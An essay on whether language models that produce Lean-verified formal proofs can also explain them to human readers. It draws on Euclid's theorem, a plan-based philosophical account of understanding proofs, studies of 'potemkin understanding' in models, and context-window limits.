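# Could a language model that writes correct formal proofs also explain them to humans?

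## What does a proof checker certify, and what would count as an explanation?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Almost every proof in a journal or textbook is informal, meaning it is written in prose and symbols for readers who can fill in the gaps themselves. A formal proof leaves no gaps and is written in a fully precise language, so a program can check every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) remarks in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but in practice it has so many steps that a computer is needed.

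A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. There are many, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its main shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in some 2.5 million lines, and anyone writing a new proof in Lean can cite them.

Formalization translates an informal statement or proof into a formal one, and informalization translates formal text back into prose. Formalization used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that, Hales reports, its AI generated in 11 days. It has 13 million lines. A language model, an AI system that generates text and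 computer code, can therefore produce a proof that a computer accepts but that no person is likely to read in full. Whether the same model could explain the proof depends on what the computer's acceptance establishes and on what counts as an explanation.

### What the kernel checks

Lean has a small program at its centre, the kernel, which "does nothing other than check proof terms", according to the official manual, the Lean Language Reference. A proof term is the complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. People and models rarely write proof terms directly. They write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to make progress on a goal (a statement still to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it). A tactic may finish the goal, replace it with smaller goals, or fail, sometimes after a long automatic search. Each successful tactic builds a piece of the proof term,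 and the kernel checks the result. A faulty tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message, as the manual's *Tactic Proofs* points out, but it cannot make the kernel accept a wrong proof.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file relies on. Kernels have had bugs, and *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a fix for one, but the kernel's check is still a far stronger guarantee than a human referee can usually give.

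That guarantee applies to the formal statement, though, and somebody has to check that the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious short version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false, because the equation holds when all three are 0. Lean still compiles it without any warning, because the statement is well formed even though it has no proof. Trying to prove it would expose this mistake, but would not expose one that made the theorem easier.

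Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone requires around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. In other cases, the formal code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. This is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code attached in a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that it does.

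A proof that Lean accepts may also depend on unproved assumptions. Authors can leave a proof unfinished by using the placeholder `sorry`, and the editor will still mark a theorem as successful if an earlier result it depends on contains `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to print the list of axioms behind a theorem. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. For both, it recommends a stricter tool that compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy and can check the proof with several independent kernels, though this tool would not catch a human error in the trusted copy.

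All of this concerns whether the right theorem is true. For explanation, it matters more that Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. In the words of the Lean Language Reference, there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another". A proof based on one beautiful idea and a proof that checks ten thousand cases get the same verdict from the kernel. That verdict therefore carries no information about the differences between proofs of one theorem, and those differences are what make a proof worth explaining.

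### Euclid's theorem in prose and in Lean

One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which means that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. A modern version runs as follows.

*Let n! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and consider n! + 1. This number is greater than 1, so some prime p divides it. Suppose that p is not larger than n. Then p is one of the numbers we multiplied to get n!, so p divides n!. But p also divides n! + 1, so it divides the difference between them, which is 1. No prime divides 1. So p is larger than n.*

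Here is the same argument in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem primes_unbounded (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by
  have h0 : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := by
    have := n.factorial_pos
    omega
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd h0
  refine ⟨p, hp, ?_⟩
  by_contra hle
  have h1 : p ∣ n.factorial := hp.dvd_factorial.mpr (by omega)
  have h2 : p ∣ 1 := (Nat.dvd_add_right h1).mp hdvd
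  have h3 : p ≤ 1 := Nat.le_of_dvd Nat.one_pos h2
  have h4 : 2 ≤ p := hp.two_le
  omega
```

The `theorem` line states that for each n there is a prime p larger than n. The lines under `h0` establish that n! + 1 is not 1. The `obtain` line uses a Mathlib theorem, that every number except 1 has a prime factor, to get a prime factor p of n! + 1. The `refine` line supplies p as the required prime, which leaves only n < p to show, and `by_contra` assumes the opposite. Then h1 states that p divides n! (the upright bar means "divides"), h2 that p divides 1, h3 that p is at most 1, and h4 that p is at least 2.

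The last line is the tactic `omega`. The Lean community's *Automation* describes it as solving problems in linear arithmetic over the whole numbers by breaking each side of an equation or inequality into combinations of "atoms", terms it does not break down further. Here n! is an atom, so the tactic treats it as a single variable. The proof uses `omega` three times. The first two uses are routine steps, from "n! is positive" to "n! + 1 is not 1" and from "p is not larger than n" to "p is at most n". The third shows that p ≤ 1 and 2 ≤ p cannot both hold, which completes the proof. All three look the same on the page, and none shows which facts the tactic used.

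The bigger loss is the prominence of n! + 1. Choosing that number is the main idea of the proof, but in the Lean version it first appears in a routine check that something is not equal to 1. A reader who did not already know the proof would have little reason to notice it there. The other idea, that a number dividing both n! and n! + 1 must divide 1, appears only as the name of a library theorem, `Nat.dvd_add_right`. Mathlib's own proof, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* reproduces, is a little clearer because its first line defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1, but it doesn't explain why that number was chosen either.

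The prose version also leaves things out. It assumes that every number above 1 has a prime factor, which needs a proof. The course notes *Infinitely Many Primes* say that people who write proofs by hand leave out a great deal "without even realizing it" and count on an intelligent reader to supply it. Someone writing in Lean can leave out whatever the software can supply, and there is no reason to expect that to match what a human reader can supply.

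### Restatement, plan and insight

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the certificate is not enough because academic mathematics "is about understanding, not just about getting answers". The argument is partly that people are curious and partly practical. Someone who lacks the relevant understanding cannot work out which question to ask, so a supply of correct answers is less useful than it sounds.

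However, a model might be able to explain a proof at one level but not another, so it helps to separate three levels of explanation.

A restatement puts the steps into words. For the Lean proof above, it would read: "n! + 1 is not 1, so it has a prime factor p. Assume p is at most n. Then p divides n!, so p divides 1, so p is at most 1. But p is at least 2, a contradiction." This is correct, and readers can follow it without learning Lean, but like the code, it gives each step about the same weight.

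A plan gives the strategy and the key steps. To find a prime above n, construct a number that no prime up to n can divide, then take any prime factor of it. The number n! + 1 works because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by anything from 2 to n. The rest is routine. *Infinitude of Primes*, a web page that sets several proofs beside their Lean versions, gives the argument in a single sentence: if all primes were at most n, a prime divisor of n! + 1 would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide 1. This is admirably concise, but it reads as a shorter restatement of the proof because it doesn't mention the purpose of n! + 1, and it doesn't give the reader a sense of what to do next.

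An insight is an account of why the method works that lets the reader use the method elsewhere. Here the insight is roughly that adding 1 to a common multiple of several numbers greater than 1 gives a number that none of them divides. Someone who understands this can try to prove, for example, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 (3, 7, 11, 19 and so on). By the same reasoning, for any n, all prime factors of 4·n! − 1 are larger than n. They are also odd, so each leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4. If they all left remainder 1, so would their product, but 4·n! − 1 leaves remainder 3. At least one of these primes therefore leaves remainder 3, and it is larger than n.

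The same person can also see where the method stops working. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the natural candidate is 4·n! + 1. When n = 2, this is 9, which is 3 × 3, and 3 leaves remainder 3. Two numbers that leave remainder 3 multiply to a number that leaves remainder 1, so the last step of the argument fails and the proof needs another idea. Someone who had only the restatement would have to find the insight themselves to see this.

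### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

The division into levels is rough, but it has some support in the philosophy of mathematics. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris start from Henri Poincaré's observation that a person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it if the steps seem "engendered by caprice". On their account, a person understands a proof if and only if she has rationally reconstructed its underlying plan.

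They define a plan as a tree. The root is the intention to prove the theorem, and each intention that nobody can carry out in one step branches into a sequence of more specific ones, until the tips are single inferences. For Euclid's theorem, the root is "show that some prime is larger than n". It branches into "find a prime factor p of n! + 1" and "show that p is larger than n", and the second branches again into the steps of the contradiction. Reconstructing the plan has two parts, tracking and rationality. In the tracking part, the reader recovers the shape of the tree. In the rationality part, she reproduces the decision behind each branching by her own reasoning, and so can see why someone with that goal would choose those steps.

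A restatement lists the tips of the tree in order. A plan, in the sense of the previous section, supplies the upper branches, and an insight supplies what the reader needs for the rationality part. Hamami and Morris also note that the reasoning that turns an intention into a subplan is closely related to the tactics of proof assistants. This seems right. A tactic takes a goal and returns smaller goals, so a tactic proof like the Lean text above already contains much of the tree, except where a tactic like omega proves a whole branch in one step, but it doesn't include the reasons for the branchings.

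Their main case is James McKay's short proof of a theorem of Cauchy's about groups. (A group is a collection of elements with a multiplication, including an identity element, written 1, and an inverse for every element.) According to the theorem, if a prime p divides the number n of elements in a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p. McKay considers all ordered strings of p elements whose product is 1. The first p − 1 entries can be any elements, and they determine the last, so there are nᵖ⁻¹ strings. Two strings belong to the same family if one is a rotation of the other. A string whose entries are all equal is alone in its family, and there is one such string for each solution of xᵖ = 1. Every other family has p members. If there are r solutions and s larger families, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it also divides r.

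Checking this takes a few minutes, but a reader may still wonder why anyone would think of those strings, or of rotating them. Hamami and Morris place this failure in the rationality part, because the reader has the tree but cannot reproduce its first decision. McKay's introduction motivates that decision with the case p = 2. In the group's multiplication table, each row contains the identity exactly once. If ab = 1 then ba = 1, so the identities off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. The table has an even number of rows, so the number of identities on the diagonal is also even, and those mark the solutions of x² = 1. For a general prime, strings of length p replace the table entries and rotation replaces reflection. The argument is the same and the reader has no new step to verify, but the choice of strings no longer looks arbitrary.

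This is modest evidence, since it rests on one proof chosen for the paper and an imaginary puzzled reader. But it shows that an explanation can add something that no amount of further checking would. It also gives a way to identify what a disappointing explanation lacks, because the plan is a tree and one can point to the branch the reader failed to reconstruct.

I don't think Hamami and Morris's definition of understanding a proof covers everything that "insight" means here. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad listed abilities that people associate with understanding a proof, including the ability to generalize it. Hamami and Morris assign that ability to verifying proofs, which looks wrong for Euclid's theorem. To extend its proof to primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, someone has to see what n! + 1 was for, and verifying the steps alone would bring them no closer to that.

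Hamami and Morris argue that the account can apply to a machine-written proof even if the machine had no plan, because a reader can proceed as if a rational planner had produced it. They add that people already do this with proofs found partly by luck. Their example of a machine-written proof is a short induction from a 2022 language model, which looks just like a textbook proof. It is harder to determine whether every correct proof has a plan that a person could grasp, or to settle the old dispute over whether an unintelligible proof is a proof at all.

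### Meaningful to whom?

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on the reader. On the plan-based account, this is because reproducing a decision takes know-how, and readers differ in their know-how. For a number theorist, the words "factorial plus one" may be a complete explanation of Euclid's theorem. She quickly reconstructs the rest and is more likely to ask what else the method can prove. A mathematician from another field wants the plan in two or three sentences and will supply the details.

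A student needs more explanation, and of a different kind, such as why a number that divides two others also divides their difference. A numerical example would help. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 121, which is 11 × 11, and 11 is larger than 5. The example would also correct the common belief that n! + 1 is always prime. A specialist would find all this tedious, and in a long proof too much detail could make the upper part of the tree harder to see. So the question "can the model explain the proof?" needs to specify the reader and the level. A model might give a specialist a serviceable plan for a research-level proof but have nothing to offer a student, or write engaging introductions for students that a specialist finds empty.

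### Being able to explain and doing so unasked

If someone gives a language model the Lean statement of Euclid's theorem and asks for a proof, the dozen lines above fully answer the request. They contain no explanation, but this does not show that the model is unable to give one, since nobody asked for it. A model's ability to explain a proof on request is different from its tendency to include an explanation when asked only for a proof, and the two require different evidence.

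A model's ordinary output shows whether it explains its proofs by default. Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so the kernel's acceptance is no evidence either way. Testing whether the model can explain a proof requires asking it to, naming the reader, specifying the level wanted, and allowing follow-up questions. For Euclid's theorem, a good follow-up would be whether n! − 1 would work as well as n! + 1 (it would, for n ≥ 3) and whether n! + 2 would (it would not, because it is even for n ≥ 2, so its prime factor might be 2).

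A model could do badly on one count and well on the other. It might produce only bare code until asked, and then answer every such question correctly. Or it might attach a fluent summary to every proof but be unable to say what the 1 is for. The summary might also describe a different argument from the one the kernel checked, which is a problem of faithfulness. Unreadable Lean files are therefore good evidence of how models behave by default, but rather poor evidence of what they could explain.

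## Why should a model that can prove also be able to explain?

There is some reason to expect that a model able to prove a theorem could also explain the proof. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, holds that formal proofs need not be opaque, because AI can describe them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, he gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a definition of "prime" and the statement that there are infinitely many primes. Working without Mathlib, it defined the factorial, wrote a proof that Lean accepted, and outlined Euclid's strategy in prose. This is encouraging, but Euclid's argument appears in many textbooks, so the model could have written the same outline without looking at its Lean file.

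It is harder to be optimistic about new theorems. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that when a model produces a checkable, human-readable proof, others can study and generalize its techniques. That is surely right, but it assumes the proof is readable. In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) asked an audience of mathematicians to imagine systems that prove lemmas at the push of a button, and to consider what would happen if the proofs were terrible.

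Nobody seems to have published the full argument from proving to explaining. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Finding a hard proof takes something like a plan.
2. The model that found the proof has also learned to write mathematical prose.
3. Translating a proof one already has is easier than finding it.
4. A reader can question the model as often as she likes.

One could draw any of three conclusions from these arguments. The strongest is that a model which proves a hard theorem must be able to explain the proof. A more cautious one is that it probably can, if asked. The weakest is that some model, whether or not it found the proof, can explain it given the finished proof and enough computation.

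The "must" claim requires premises 1 to 3 to hold without exception. It also requires an unlisted premise, that a model with a plan can put the plan into words. People often can't do this. For example, a fluent speaker follows rules of grammar that she couldn't state. "Probably can" requires the same premises to hold most of the time, and the fourth premise gives the reader a way to recover from a poor first answer. "Some model can" doesn't require the model to have a plan, because the model that explains the proof need not be the one that found it. Explaining only has to be feasible, not easier than finding the proof. This claim still assumes that the proof has an explanation humans could grasp, which might be false for some proofs.

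### Does finding a proof take a plan?

Human mathematicians who can prove a theorem have nearly always been able to explain it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe that for most of mathematical history, proving a new theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, ties proof and understanding even more closely, arguing that understanding a proof involves seeing how someone could have discovered it. But De Toffoli and Duede think that AI proofs have broken this connection, and some older software also finds proofs without anything resembling a plan. The Wolfram Institute's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* presents a complicated proof whose steps a program generated "purely automatically, without any human guidance". Such a program doesn't produce prose explanations either, so the ability to prove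 doesn't guarantee the ability to explain in general, though at best it could for language models.

Language models can also reach a proof by trial and error. West (2025), a user of the Lean community's chat forum, reported that GPT-5 had completed a proof by repeatedly making small changes and correcting the errors Lean found until none were left. West asked whether it mattered how the proof came about. Another user replied that it didn't if the aim was to get Lean to accept the proof, but that it might if the aim was to learn something.

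GPT-5 may have had a plan here. Someone with an excellent plan also spends hours fixing small errors, so it is hard to tell planning from guessing from the outside. Guessing alone can't produce a proof of a hard theorem. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible tactics at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, so something has to narrow the choice. That could be a trained sense of which step looks promising, which a model might have without being able to say anything useful about it. Chess programs are like this. Nesterov (2026) remarks in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that neural networks beat grandmasters, yet no human can look at the numbers inside one and explain what chess insight it uses.

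A second worry is that many agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) might assemble a proof that none of them has seen as a whole. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the machine proof of that hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Because a model's context window is limited, it seems unlikely that any one agent saw the whole proof at once. If each agent proved only a few lemmas, none of them may be able to explain how the whole proof works.

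A decent reply is that, on Hamami and Morris's account, a plan is a tree with a short top. Some person or agent had to divide the work into lemmas that fit together, and a list of those lemmas with the reasons for choosing them would already be a plan. Nobody running a large human project remembers every lemma either. The reply fails if the agents piled up lemmas until they had enough, because then there would be no reasons to list. The line count may also exaggerate the difficulty. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who produced the proof with Anthropic's models, later said that he had gone for length as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

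So the first premise is too weak to support "must". This weakness matters less for the other conclusions, because a plan that nobody had when the proof was written can sometimes be found afterwards. A model can read the proof as if a rational planner had written it, as Hamami and Morris suggest a person can. This will usually take more work than reporting a plan it already had.

### Is explaining easier than finding?

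The second premise, about prose, is the safest of the four. OpenAI's October 2026 collection has both papers and Lean code, so one company's models can evidently produce both kinds of text, though this doesn't show that the prose is good. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) divides doing mathematics into having ideas for theorems, proving them, writing them down and reorganizing everything to make it clearer. Dynomight finds AI good at some of these and "still pretty bad at others".

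Experience with formalization gives some support to the third premise, about translation. In the Scientific American interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the fastest way to produce a formal proof was to find the human proof first and then convert it. But that is translation in the opposite direction, from prose into Lean, and Lean can check whether the formal proof is complete, which no program does for an explanation.

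A bigger problem is that "translating" describes only the lowest level of explanation, which is restating the proof. Explaining the plan requires the model to decide what to leave out, and explaining an insight may require something that the proof does not contain.

An example of Avigad's shows how this can happen. The number 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². In general, if two whole numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. One proof is the identity

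(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

which anyone can check by multiplying out. Lean can prove it in one line with `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities. A model would have no trouble restating this: expand both sides, and on the right the two terms in abcd cancel. The reader would still have no idea where the right-hand side came from.

The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi, and multiplying the two gives a² + b², called the norm. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which is the theorem. This proof also explains the expressions on the right-hand side that looked like a lucky guess. Since (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, they are the two parts of the product.

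The one-line Lean proof doesn't mention Gaussian integers. To get from that proof to this insight, a model has to bring in an idea from elsewhere, which in general could be as hard as finding a new proof. It is easy here because number theory textbooks cover Gaussian integers. For a theorem that was open until recently, the corresponding idea may not be written down anywhere.

The third premise therefore holds for restatements, probably holds for most plans, and is doubtful for insights. That makes it less certain that a model that can prove can probably also explain, but the weaker claim that some model can do both is better supported. Finding proofs has become surprisingly cheap. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) covers ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 each, though it didn't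 mention how many other problems it had tried. An explanation that cost ten times as much as the proof would violate the third premise but still be well worth buying.

### Asking again

A reader can ask a model the same question repeatedly, while a human author may get tired, move to another field or die. This is already useful. In October 2026 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was trying to read an AI-written proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve certain problems approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her account of asking the OpenAI model Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee. The model gave her reasonable statements by combining claims scattered throughout the paper.

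Repeated questioning is less good at detecting mistakes. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who often asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he gives any promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. He finds that their objections save time, but that their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. If three models each had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a given mistake, all three would miss it one time in a thousand, but if they all miss it for the same reason, the chance stays at one in ten however many models he consults.

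One way around this is to get some of the answers from Lean. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built "explorable proofs", in which a reader asks questions about a written proof and the software runs a linked Lean version to help answer them. This should work well for questions about which facts a step depends on. It is harder to see how running the Lean proof could help a student who wants to know why anyone would consider n! + 1. Cohn's argument about understanding also implies that a very lost reader may not know what to ask.

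### Proofs as programs

Software gives a more everyday reason for optimism. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a type, which describes a kind of data, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces data of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks the proof by checking that the program has the right type.

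The Lean proof of Euclid's theorem is thus in effect a program that takes a number n and returns a prime p, together with evidence that p is larger than n. Programmers routinely ask language models what unfamiliar code does, and often get a helpful answer. Writing Lean proofs is also similar to programming. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software research company Galois, describes realistic Lean projects as a kind of engineering, in which people spend much of their time choosing abstractions, reorganizing code and fixing failures. So perhaps the skill of explaining programs carries over to proofs.

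Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, describes what that skill might consist of. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained software. He also built a system for understanding programs by recognizing familiar patterns, which he calls motifs. The system translated a program into a minimal notation for functions, searched for motifs from a library, and replaced each one it found with a short call to the library version. A motif might not be visible at first, so the search could involve rewriting the program into equivalent forms. Letovsky hoped the result would be shorter and easier to understand, because it would consist of things the reader already knew.

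Applied to proofs, this suggests that an incomprehensible proof may have a comprehensible equivalent that the model didn't find. Letovsky measures comprehensibility mainly by size relative to a shared library. A proof gets shorter when it cites known concepts instead of rebuilding them, or when someone defines a name for a pattern that recurs in it. A model that never introduces such definitions will write proofs that are longer and harder to read than necessary. The essay cites *Compression is all you need*, by Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, which argues that the mathematics humans value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, distinguished by how well nested definitions and theorems compress it.

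This is a good account of how a model could turn a long Lean file into a plan, but it is less convincing about insight. With the Gaussian integers in the library, both proofs about sums of two squares take about a line, but only one of them explains the identity. The line calling `ring` may hide a longer proof term, which is arguably the right thing to measure, but the calculation is short even when someone writes it out in full. Letovsky replies to such doubts that size clearly matters even if other criteria are yet to be discovered. The two proofs suggest that comprehensibility and insight are different things, which Letovsky allows is possible.

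The analogy with software is weakest for testing explanations. If a model says that a function sorts a list, a programmer can check by running it on a few lists. Lean only checks a proof's type and doesn't run it. The Wolfram Institute turned its proof into a runnable function, but running it only confirms that the lemmas lead to the result. A proof has no behaviour that would show whether someone has described its idea correctly.

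Code is also easier to explain when people wrote it for others to maintain, with informative names and comments about what each part is for. A machine-written proof may have neither. A lot of software is also hard to explain. In discussing chess, Nesterov argues that programs count as successful when they run well, whether or not anyone understands them, and that the current AI boom rests on programs nobody understands. If proofs are like programs, some could be correct without anyone understanding them.

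### When producing and explaining come apart

The remaining objection is that a model could be able to prove theorems without being able to explain the proofs. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions that a person answers correctly only if she has understood the concept. Keystones work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A model may misunderstand in other ways, so it could pass the same test without understanding, which the paper calls potemkin understanding. Proving a hard new theorem used to be an excellent keystone, but a model might be able to do it without understanding the concepts involved.

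The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong (a failure rate of 0.55, where 1 is the rate from guessing). GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

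These models explained well but were bad at applying what they explained. A prover that can't explain would have the opposite problem, so the result isn't direct evidence that such provers exist. It does show that a correct explanation can be a poor guide to what else a model can do, so a fluent account of a proof may be weak evidence that the model could extend the method.

There are also reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The paper relies on examples, rather than a measured human failure rate, to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. The models are also old, and the newer ones in the study did better on one test. In that test, a model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to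 reason at length, scored 0.03. Another test used exam questions from many subjects. Models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded the answers. On this test o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66, again with 1 as guessing, so its consistency on the first test did not carry over.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that models learn to produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it, which is the direction that matters more for provers. The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, summarizing and common-sense reasoning. Each task had two versions, one for writing an answer and one for picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking. On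 7, both models did. When the wrong options were subtle, GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary fell from 100% to 19%.

They also questioned the models about texts the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house, which mentioned years of "sketching designs", and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Such errors were frequent. The paper assumed, without testing it, that people would do nearly perfectly on questions about their own writing. This is plausible for a short story, but it may not hold for proofs, because people can find their own old proofs hard to follow.

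If models still worked this way, a model could write a correct proof and then be unable to answer simple questions about it. But GPT-4 is more than three years old, and none of the tasks involved proving theorems. The paper also cites studies in which models found mistakes in their own output, so the failure wasn't universal even then. Explaining is also a form of writing, which the models were good at. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a prover could explain a proof fluently but answer questions about it wrongly, which is more awkward for a reader than getting no explanation. For example, it might give a polished account of why Euclid used n! + 1, then give a wrong answer about whether n! + 2 would have done just as well.

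## Do limited context and human training data make machine proofs more human?

No single agent could have seen the whole Riemann proof at once. That limit might make the proof easier to explain, even though it seemed like an obstacle. A model that can't take in a whole proof has to divide it into parts, as people do when they explain long proofs. Models also learn mathematics from human writing, so a mathematician might recognize the parts.

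### From a limited window to lemmas

A language model's context window is the number of tokens (short words or pieces of words) it can take into account at one time. If a proof is longer than the window, the window can't hold the proofs of all the earlier results when the model works on a late step. The model can still use an earlier result if its statement is in the window, because in Lean one theorem can cite another without repeating its proof. For example, the Lean proof of Euclid's theorem gets a prime factor of n! + 1 by citing a Mathlib theorem, without including that theorem's proof. So the model needs lemmas whose statements are much shorter than their proofs, and few enough that the relevant statements fit in the window together.

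People do the same thing, but their limit is much tighter. A lemma that takes one line to state and ten pages to prove lets a mathematician forget the ten pages. In Hamami and Morris's account of plans as trees, such lemmas would be the upper branches, and a proof built from them would already be divided into units that someone could explain.

A statement can be short without expressing an idea. The fact that n! + 1 is not 1 is very short, but it is the least interesting part of Euclid's proof. A model can also cut any proof at any line, by making everything established so far an assumption and the next line the conclusion. Cutting Euclid's proof near the end might give the lemma that if p is prime, p divides n! + 1, p is not larger than n, and p divides n!, then p is at most 1. Lean would accept this lemma, and the proof would still work. But two of the four assumptions are unnecessary,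 and no number p satisfies all four. A person would state the useful fact that only 1 divides two consecutive numbers.

There is some pressure to state the better, more general lemma, because it saves work when a model uses the same fact in several places. But the model has to detect that it has used the fact before, and a limited context window makes this difficult.

### How many windows does a proof fill?

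The strength of this pressure depends on how long proofs are relative to the context window. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1.05 million, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). A rough guess is that a line of Lean takes 15 tokens on average, since a blank line takes almost none and a dense one might take 25.

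The original Riemann proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (a module is one Lean file), according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. In late November 2026, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines and its readable edition at about 300,000. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, reports that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the original proof and the rest builds the tools it needs. If that share applies to lines, the sizes are as follows.

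| Version | Lines | Tokens, at 15 per line | Windows of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 17.4 million | 261 million | 261 |
| Final argument of the original | 1.15 million | 17 million | 17 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 4.5 million | 4.5 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 1.14 million | 1.1 |

At 10 tokens per line, the compact edition would fit in one context window with space left over. At 30 tokens per line, it would need more than two windows, and the original would need 521. The count of 76,000 lines excludes comments and blank lines. Jay reports that the compact edition has about 113,000 lines with them included.

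On any of these assumptions, the original proof was too long to fit in any model's context window, so it had to be modular. But the context limit alone would have required far fewer modules. A window of a million tokens holds about 67,000 lines, so a few hundred large pieces might have been enough. The actual modules average 99 lines, so about 670 of them would fit in one window. Their small size must have some other cause, perhaps that small files are easier to compile separately and to assign to different agents.

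This also weakens the comparison with human memory. Nobody can keep 67,000 lines of Lean in mind, so a reader needs much smaller pieces than the model does. The model has less need to divide a proof as its context window grows, and the compact edition almost fits in one already. If limited context were the main reason machine proofs resemble human ones, longer windows would make them less human.

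A model may be able to use less of its context window than advertised. Chaudhuri (2025) asked in *Context Rot in MLTP*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, whether theorem provers suffer from "context rot", the tendency of models to do worse as their input gets longer. Chaudhuri also asked whether anyone had measured success against the length of a proof's chain of dependencies. The only measurement anyone offered was for competition problems, where accuracy rose as the model used more tokens. That doesn't answer the question, because competition problems need little context. If context rot is severe, models have more reason to divide their proofs than the table suggests.

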